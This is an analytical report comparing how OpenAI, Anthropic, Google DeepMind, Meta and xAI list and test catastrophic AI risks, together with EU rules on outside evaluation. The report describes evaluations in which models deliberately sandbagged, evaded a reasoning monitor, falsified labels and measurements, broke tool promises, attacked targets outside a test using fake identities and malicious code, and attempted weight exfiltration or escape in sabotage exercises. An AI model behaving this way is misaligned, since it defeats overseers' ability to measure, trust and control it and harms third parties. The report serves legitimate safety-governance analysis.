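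| Nuclear and radiological | Enabling a radiological threat, or enabling or greatly speeding up a nuclear one, without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI calls these responses "potential" and sets no capability threshold for any of the five risks, such as how autonomous a model must be, or how often it must sandbag, before the response applies.

Long-range autonomy and replication are easy to confuse. A model that planned and carried out a cyberattack over several days would have long-range autonomy even if its developer could switch it off at any time. A replicating model would also keep itself running, for example by copying itself to rented servers and earning the money to pay for them.

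### Autonomy and replication

METR was already testing the autonomy of OpenAI's models before the demotion. In February 2025, METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before release, along with some technical background and a selection of OpenAI's scores. It ran preliminary tests of general autonomy and AI research skills and placed the model somewhere between GPT-4o and o1, which was consistent with OpenAI's results.

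METR went on to test o3 that April. The o3 system card was the first that OpenAI issued under the new framework, and its risk ratings covered only the three Tracked Categories. In its next assessment, for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR examined both autonomy and replication, four months after OpenAI had demoted them. This assessment was more ambitious than the one for GPT-4.5. METR considered whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, replicating on its own or sabotaging its developers' work, and concluded that this was unlikely. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours about half the time.

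The chapters on capabilities, alignment and monitoring in Astra's system card contain no tests by METR, although METR joined OpenAI's embedded pilot two months later. OpenAI also reported no outside test of self-improvement, even though this is the one part of the old autonomy category that it still tracks. It published results from SecureBio for biology and from Irregular for cyberattacks, but relied on five of its own evaluations for self-improvement.

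Replication is the least documented of the autonomy risks. In 2023, OpenAI would have rated a model Critical if it could copy itself out of the company's systems under existing security, for that alone. For Astra, OpenAI ran sabotage exercises in a reconstruction of its own systems. It told the model to do an ordinary coding job while secretly doing a second task, such as transferring protected weights (the files that make up a model), launching an unapproved version or switching off monitoring. In another exercise, Astra had to break out of a restricted environment. A replicating model might need to take steps like these, but OpenAI did not report testing whether Astra could then obtain servers and money and keep itself running.

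The framework does not specify what evidence would lead OpenAI to track replication again. Without regularly testing a model's whole ability to replicate, OpenAI is unlikely to find that evidence until a model replicates somewhere it is not allowed to.

### Sandbagging and deception

The 2023 framework had no entry for sandbagging, so including it in the research class raised its status. Outside testers were already interested in it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes pre-release tests in which GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The model also gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It deceived less often than o3, and its behaviour depended heavily on the goals in its instructions.

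In 2026, Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six simulated scenarios. In one, Astra had to label data for research on AI welfare. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, according to OpenAI's system card.

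UK AISI designed a new test after AI models attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included creating fake identities and making useful contributions to a project to build trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one. UK AISI also looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none.

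A separate set of UK AISI tests is more relevant to sandbagging because it examined written reasoning, which might reveal that a model is sandbagging. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions on how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. UK AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test evasion directly and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

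OpenAI itself ran the most direct test of sandbagging. It told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

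This is a problem for OpenAI's response to sandbagging, because the company has to notice sandbagging before it can overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities. In biology, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, which raises the estimate for a model that openly declines to answer but doesn't correct for deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI described no allowance for such answers in its self-improvement tests either, where it rated Astra below High.

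OpenAI could fairly reply that Astra underperformed in these tests only because it was told to, whereas the Research Category covers a model's tendency to sandbag as well as its ability. But the same results suggest that a hidden tendency would be hard to rule out.

### Whether OpenAI had to allow the testing

The framework did not require OpenAI to arrange these outside tests, and OpenAI largely set their terms. METR tested GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

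Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 in comparing how often models detected that they were being tested. Some evaluators had spent more than two weeks with o3. These organisations were doing different work, so the figures don't establish a trend, but outsiders were covering more kinds of misbehaviour without always getting more time.

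Evaluators of tracked risks have had similar trouble. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that opened up GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version.

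Which risks get outside testing seems to depend more on the supply of specialist testers than on OpenAI's list. When the new framework came out, METR and Apollo already had their own methods and staff for testing autonomy and scheming, and had already worked with OpenAI. Scheming was being tested externally before the framework gave it its own entry, but no outside organisation measured persuasion even when it was listed. An established evaluator can ask for access to each new model, and people would notice a refusal. This explanation is an inference from a handful of risks, and the Hugging Face incident was probably the main reason interest in loss of control grew during 2026.

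OpenAI could still end the arrangement without breaking its framework. In August 2026, it wrote that it intended to involve external organisations as its new approach to safeguards developed, but it set no minimum for that involvement. A firmer duty may come from outside the framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI defines loss of control to include any autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

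### Two views of the research class

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, mostly approved of the new structure. He welcomed the Research Categories and thought the structure showed clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. The old framework had one sentence on misalignment, which he found extremely frustrating, and the new one covers misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. He called the new clause on outside evaluation weaker than the 2023 promise of independent audits but more honest, because he thought OpenAI had ignored that promise.

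However, he noted that OpenAI's promise to publish results leaves out long-range autonomy, even though that ability may trigger the safeguards against misalignment. He also said it was unclear whether OpenAI will measure the research-class risks at all. He worried that OpenAI seemed willing to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment. A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing.

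Mowshowitz strongly disliked the demotion of long-range autonomy and replication. He argued that autonomy was advancing quickly and cited RepliBench, a new replication benchmark. Its results, published that same week, suggested that models were close to being able to replicate. More fundamentally, he rejected a system that defends only against harms someone can describe in detail, since a very capable model might cause harm in a way nobody had described.

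He proposed keeping the 2023 wording as the Critical threshold for replication. The High threshold would be the same ability in a model that needed more explicit human instructions. If no good test existed, OpenAI would judge qualitatively and treat a model it suspected of reaching High as if it had. He also expected OpenAI to give outside testers very little time and then dismiss the problems they found. Apollo had three days with Astra, which fits his prediction about time. OpenAI did at least publish the unfavourable findings from Apollo and UK AISI.

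Much of the disagreement arises because the move to the research class affected risks differently. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards gained an entry of their own, which supports Stein-Perlman's view. Mowshowitz has the better argument on replication, which lost a threshold at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. OpenAI said it demoted replication because its threat model was immature, and a vague threshold could lead to arbitrary ratings. But the framework already relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached High in biology or cybersecurity, so OpenAI could have judged replication the same way until it had better tests.

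### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Neither writer objected to the demotion of nuclear risk. Stein-Perlman had no opinion on it, and Mowshowitz considered biology by far the biggest of the CBRN threats. Mowshowitz was surprised, though, that OpenAI and the government had not yet solved the problem of classified information.

OpenAI's argument about classified information is convincing for weapon design, because a company without the secret answers cannot tell whether its model has given useful help or plausible nonsense. The argument is weaker for the rest of the category. A radiological weapon can be as simple as a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, so much of the difficulty is obtaining the material. OpenAI's definition also includes help in gaining access to a nuclear threat, which need not involve design secrets. The company said it would prioritize nuclear risks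 because they are probably much more severe, but that reason is separate from secrecy.

OpenAI had also shown that it could study part of the nuclear risk. Its o1 system card of December 2024 reported scores on several sets of nuclear and radiological questions that used only unclassified information. OpenAI acknowledged that this limited its conclusions, and that a comprehensive assessment would require work with the US Department of Energy. Such partial tests could have continued under either class.

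Anthropic did work with that department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. In 2024, the agency's staff began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in a secure environment. After about a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It had prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see.

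Anthropic and the agency used the list to develop a classifier that flags worrying conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests on artificial conversations and was already running on some Claude traffic.

That figure measures how well a filter recognises dangerous conversations. It does not measure how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic has published little about what the agency's testers found on that. A classified outside test can inform a developer and a government while the public learns almost nothing. Still, the project shows that secrecy does not have to prevent outside testing. If anything, secrecy is a reason to bring in a government tester, because the developer's own staff cannot check the answers.

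OpenAI's framework allows for a similar arrangement, since the company promises in it to consult US national security officials about how to assess nuclear risk. But OpenAI does not mention one in its published accounts of the outside testing of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's capability assessment has no nuclear part. OpenAI also promised to check whether its models refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons, but its main jailbreak tests for Astra cover biology, violence and cyberattacks, with no separate nuclear score. The US government may have tested OpenAI's models in secret, and neither side would necessarily announce such tests.

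## Reclassified risks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI was the third developer in six months to drop a threshold for self-replication, after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in October 2024 and Google DeepMind in February 2025. The developers have agreed less about manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks. xAI, the maker of Grok, listed harmful manipulation in 2026.

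The table tracks five risks from each company's first framework to its latest. Anthropic's latest version dates from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and xAI's from June 2026. Meta also replaced its framework in 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Threshold in 2023; checkpoint from October 2024; neither since February 2026 | Separate autonomy category in 2024; none since February 2025 | No category of its own | No category of its own |
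| Misalignment or loss of control | Own threshold since February 2026 | In the framework since February 2025 | Added in 2026 | On the list since February 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | An example of misuse in 2023; "ongoing assessment" from October 2024; no threshold since February 2026 | On the list throughout | On the list throughout | Own domain since June 2026 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | On the list until February 2026 | Added after the 2024 version | Never on the list | On the list in June 2026 |
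| Manipulation | A footnote in 2024; no threshold | Added in September 2025 | Never on the list | Added in June 2026 |

### From self-replication to loss of control

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) named two general sources of catastrophic risk, deliberate misuse and models that act and replicate on their own. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and placed its existing models at level 2. A model needed level 3 safeguards if it had an overall success rate of 50% on tasks that tested for early signs of replication. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, advised on those tests. At level 3, Anthropic had to protect the model well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it, and could not release it until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic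 fell behind on these safeguards, it had to pause training.

The October 2024 revision replaced this threshold with a checkpoint. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint did not automatically trigger level 3, but Anthropic aimed to have level 3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. It also promised to test further and to review its list of thresholds for additional risks, citing replication as one ability that might need attention at that stage. This was a clearer route back than OpenAI later offered, because a test result would start the review.

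Anthropic said that replication, at the levels it had first considered, did not need level 3 safeguards. It had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning and no longer committed to any particular action. The first complaint is largely fair, since Anthropic gave no evidence for its conclusion. The second is slightly overstated, because Anthropic still had to test for the checkpoint and review its thresholds afterwards.

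On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that during the first year it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with tests it considered stronger before it changed the policy. One reading of the policy required a formal amendment first.

By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That threshold is more demanding than the checkpoint, so the models had presumably passed the checkpoint as well, but Anthropic had not restored a threshold for replication.

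Anthropic promoted a related risk, misalignment. Its 2025 policy required it to make a case about the dangers of misaligned goals once a model crossed that research threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but the judgement was more subjective than the company wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one on Opus 4.6 that month. Two weeks later, Anthropic gave misalignment its own threshold. OpenAI said it demoted replication because the threat models were immature, whereas Anthropic responded to a poor measurement by publishing more about the risk.

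The new threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic is mainly worried about models inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. A model that escaped and paid for its own servers would not necessarily meet the threshold.

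Google DeepMind (2024) listed autonomy as a separate domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The next version, Google DeepMind (2025), dropped the separate autonomy domain and covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. The company does not appear to have explained the removal at the time.

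The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on past changes, which should make later ones easier to trace. It also sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could help a model hide its actions or recognise a test. This level is separate from the framework's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, so "tracked" does not mean the same thing here as in OpenAI's Tracked Categories.

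### Cyberattacks and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's first policy had no separate threshold for cyberattacks but covered them under its general threshold for misuse, which required level 3 safeguards for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic began with biological weapons and planned to develop threat models for cyberattacks with outside experts.

In 2024 Anthropic moved cyber operations to a new list of capabilities under "ongoing assessment", as the only entry. It said it did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards it would require, and it intended to settle both in a later version of the framework. It thought level 3 might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills.

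This list resembled OpenAI's Research Categories, except that Anthropic also promised to test for cyber capabilities and document any salient results. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. But it could test before or after deployment, so the first results might come after the public had the model.

The later version came in February 2026 and did not set a cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, has four thresholds:

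- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automated research and development, above all in AI itself

Anthropic's February policy no longer includes the list of risks for ongoing assessment. It also drops nuclear and radiological weapons, which had shared a threshold with chemical and biological ones, even though the US nuclear agency had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024. The policy's changelog describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation, but doesn't list the risks that no longer have a threshold. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has expanded its framework from biosecurity in 2024 to all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

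The rewrite also changed what it means for a risk to be on Anthropic's list. Previously, when a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to put specified safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The thresholds now come with recommendations for the whole industry and a summary of what Anthropic itself plans to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if others don't, because if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow. But it leaves open whether the change will do good overall, which depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

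Being listed still has one firm consequence, which is that Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering at least the threat models behind the four thresholds. The report must also state how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess. In some ways this is stricter than the old policy, since the report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and include some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic can add cyberattacks or nuclear weapons to a report, but the policy does not require it to.

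### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" through interactions with the model, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

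This wording avoids one weakness of OpenAI's old scale, which compared a model with an undefined "country-wide change agent". It also covers both behaviour and belief, which did not change together in the petition experiments. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, sets its threshold at severe harm, so the two companies apparently disagree about whether manipulation could plausibly become that harmful, or about how sure a developer should be before it starts monitoring for it.

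According to the announcement, the update drew on lessons from earlier versions and on work with experts in industry, academia and government. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants.

Google DeepMind (2026) described the method the following March. Researchers measured each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a baseline group without AI or to one of two conditions with a model, which the company calls explicit and non-explicit steering. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again, tested whether participants' behaviour had changed, gave them a survey and debriefed them.

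The baseline matters because people may also change their minds after reading ordinary material. Comparing the groups shows how much the AI adds, which is close to what OpenAI means by a "net new" risk. The company also measured how well manipulation works and how likely a model is to attempt it. Together, these measurements let a developer distinguish a model that rarely manipulates but is good at it from one that often tries and fails.

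Google DeepMind still called its harmful manipulation threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. The next version of its framework, published on 17 April, kept harmful manipulation among the misuse risks, alongside CBRN and cyber. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the only version published without a press release.

Adding the category does not seem to have brought in outside testers. Google DeepMind presented the study as its own, and no independent evaluator appears to have published a test of a Google model against the threshold. But the company published its method, so academics can repeat it on released models.

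Anthropic also left persuasion out of its 2024 policy. In a footnote, it recognised the potential dangers of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but considered the capability not yet "sufficiently understood" to include. That reasoning leaves room to add persuasion as research improves, though two years later Anthropic still has no threshold for it. OpenAI, by contrast, excluded persuasion because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm.

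xAI added manipulation for a different reason. xAI (2026) lists offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation among its risk domains, and says it follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its previous frameworks had only two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control.

### Meta's criteria for listing a risk

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in early 2025, had four criteria for listing an outcome. The outcome had to be plausible, which required Meta to identify a causal path to it and at least one scenario along that path that it could simulate. The harm had to be catastrophic, meaning large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It also had to be both net new and either instantaneous or irremediable, two criteria that closely match those OpenAI later adopted.

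OpenAI quantified the size of the harm and separately required that the risk be measurable. Meta's requirement for a scenario it could simulate might have excluded nuclear weapons on similar grounds, but Meta never had a nuclear category.

Under these criteria, Meta listed two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. One of the cyber outcomes was widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale. Such scams depend on winning and keeping a victim's trust, so Meta had identified a way for persuasion to lead to catastrophe, using criteria very similar to OpenAI's. However, Meta treated these scams as a form of cybercrime, and a test for them would be of little use in assessing political propaganda.

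Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the original risk domains and adds loss of control. In its announcement, Meta said the new version broadened the risks it evaluates and strengthened its deployment decisions. Meta also introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, beginning with one for its model Muse Spark.

### A listed risk without much force

xAI's list of risks stayed the same for more than a year, but the framework around it was weak. In its first draft, dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) covered only future models that it had not yet begun to develop. It planned to publish an update within three months, but the next version, from xAI (2025), is dated 20 August. Both drafts had the same two categories.

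xAI's August framework used a model's dishonesty as a measure of loss-of-control risk and set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 the following week with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The critic asked what threat model for loss of control would leave out coding agents. This is a good objection because a coding agent can run programs and change files, which gives it more opportunity to cause trouble than a chatbot.

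In December, xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with a new California law and again kept both categories. At xAI, the list of risks was less of a problem than what happened when a model exceeded a limit. A framework can keep every risk category and still give little protection if the developer explains away the results.

### When Anthropic has to involve outsiders

Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met.

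As a result, an outside review is compulsory only if a model crosses the research threshold, whatever other listed risks it poses. A model that could replace the world's leading specialists in developing a new biological weapon would not require one for that reason alone. When a review is required, at least one outsider must see every section of the report, including those on biology and misalignment. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review of any section at any time.

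The review terms are fairly strong. Reviewers get the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them. However, reviewers mainly examine Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, and the policy does not guarantee them access to the model for independent tests.

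The wording of the research threshold therefore matters well beyond AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been improving threefold a year, their combined effect would have grown ninefold a year, and doubling the rate of progress would make that 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall rate of progress stayed the same. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

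METR reviewed Anthropic's models and reports several times before the company said it had reached the threshold, so Anthropic allowed this work voluntarily. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten working days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. It did not assess Anthropic's compliance with a threshold or the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

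METR's staff also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

The review of the research section went much deeper, with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An internal assessment would probably not have made this disagreement public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers only part of the case for METR's view, because Anthropic redacted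 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

On 10 November, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

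Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. The rule applies to a report on a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any particular model has crossed it. But its plans for when the threshold is reached include outside review of its Risk Reports, which suggests that the November decision should lead to such a review.

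Anthropic may involve outsiders anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that embedded evaluators had begun working at the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

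## Laws that put manipulation back on the list

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the European Commission published a code of practice under which OpenAI has to assess a very similar risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks in their most advanced models: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed, and in May 2026 it published a second framework that lists all four. California's law on frontier AI barely covers manipulation, but it requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks.

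### What the European code requires

The code defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the target can be a large population or a single high-stakes decision-maker. The definition also specifically mentions conversations of several turns, in which experiments have found AI more persuasive than in single messages.

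These duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

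Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, but they have no discretion over the four themselves. A company cannot apply criteria like OpenAI's and conclude that manipulation is not severe enough to assess. Before it puts a new model on the European market, it has to take these steps for each risk:

- write scenarios in which the harm could happen
- test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including some open-ended testing
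- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
- define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached
- decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable

If a company identifies a further risk for which tiers are unsuitable, the code lets it use other criteria, but it must use tiers for the four named risks. Companies must also estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. These estimates are much like the forecasts OpenAI planned in 2023. Companies must monitor released models as well as test them.

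### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model "with regards to the systemic risk". The code treats each risk separately, so an outside test for biological risk probably doesn't satisfy the duty for manipulation. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI decide whether to have outsiders test a model.

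Evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and sound information security. The company must give them enough time and adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before release, of which only about 16 were working days.

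A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has gone through the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the code came out. The new model must not outscore the reference on benchmarks of general or risk-relevant abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship usually could not.

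Under this exemption, OpenAI could use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which proved highly persuasive in experiments, as a reference model without ever having assessed it for manipulation under the code. The only condition is that OpenAI has no other reason to think the model's risk is unacceptable. But the company would still have to run a benchmark of manipulative ability on both GPT-4o and the new model, so it could not avoid measuring persuasion altogether.

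The other exemption applies if a company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI would have difficulty using this exemption for manipulation, because researchers at UK AISI have run several of the largest persuasion experiments and the institute already tests OpenAI's models for other risks. OpenAI would have to ask the institute, which might decline or be too busy.

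If no outsider took part, the company must justify this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. People outside the Commission may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone tested a model for manipulation.

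The code also helps researchers who study released models. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where one is available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. An academic could then measure how well a model persuades when refusals don't interfere, but only after release. The "similarly safe" exemption applies here too.

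### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still obey the AI Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that it does.

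Meta may still have to deal with manipulation even though it refused to sign the code. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address. But Meta can argue for its own method of addressing it, while OpenAI has accepted the one in the code.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026), it can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request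 for information.

A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can test a model. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can order access to source code, the model's weights and anything the company's employees can use. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. The Commission can therefore demand the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised outside assessors.

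The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It judges their independence partly by any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. That could count against the evaluators who know OpenAI's models best, since many have worked under agreements with the company. Academics who study persuasion may have fewer such ties.

Outsiders can also prompt an evaluation. The AI Act created a panel of independent scientists, which can send the Commission an alert about a model if a simple majority of its members agree. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to request information, run evaluations and ask for measures. A persuasive enough experiment on a released model could therefore lead to an official test.

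So far, the Commission has concentrated on matters other than manipulation. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The answers about external evaluation could reveal that a manipulation test is missing, but the Commission has not published them.

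According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. The dispute matters less for manipulation, which does most of its damage after release. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new models are harder to monitor. The scientific panel's special meeting in October also dealt with loss of control, monitoring and self-improvement, according to the European Commission.

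The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The code's lead drafters had asked for 100 in the safety unit. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

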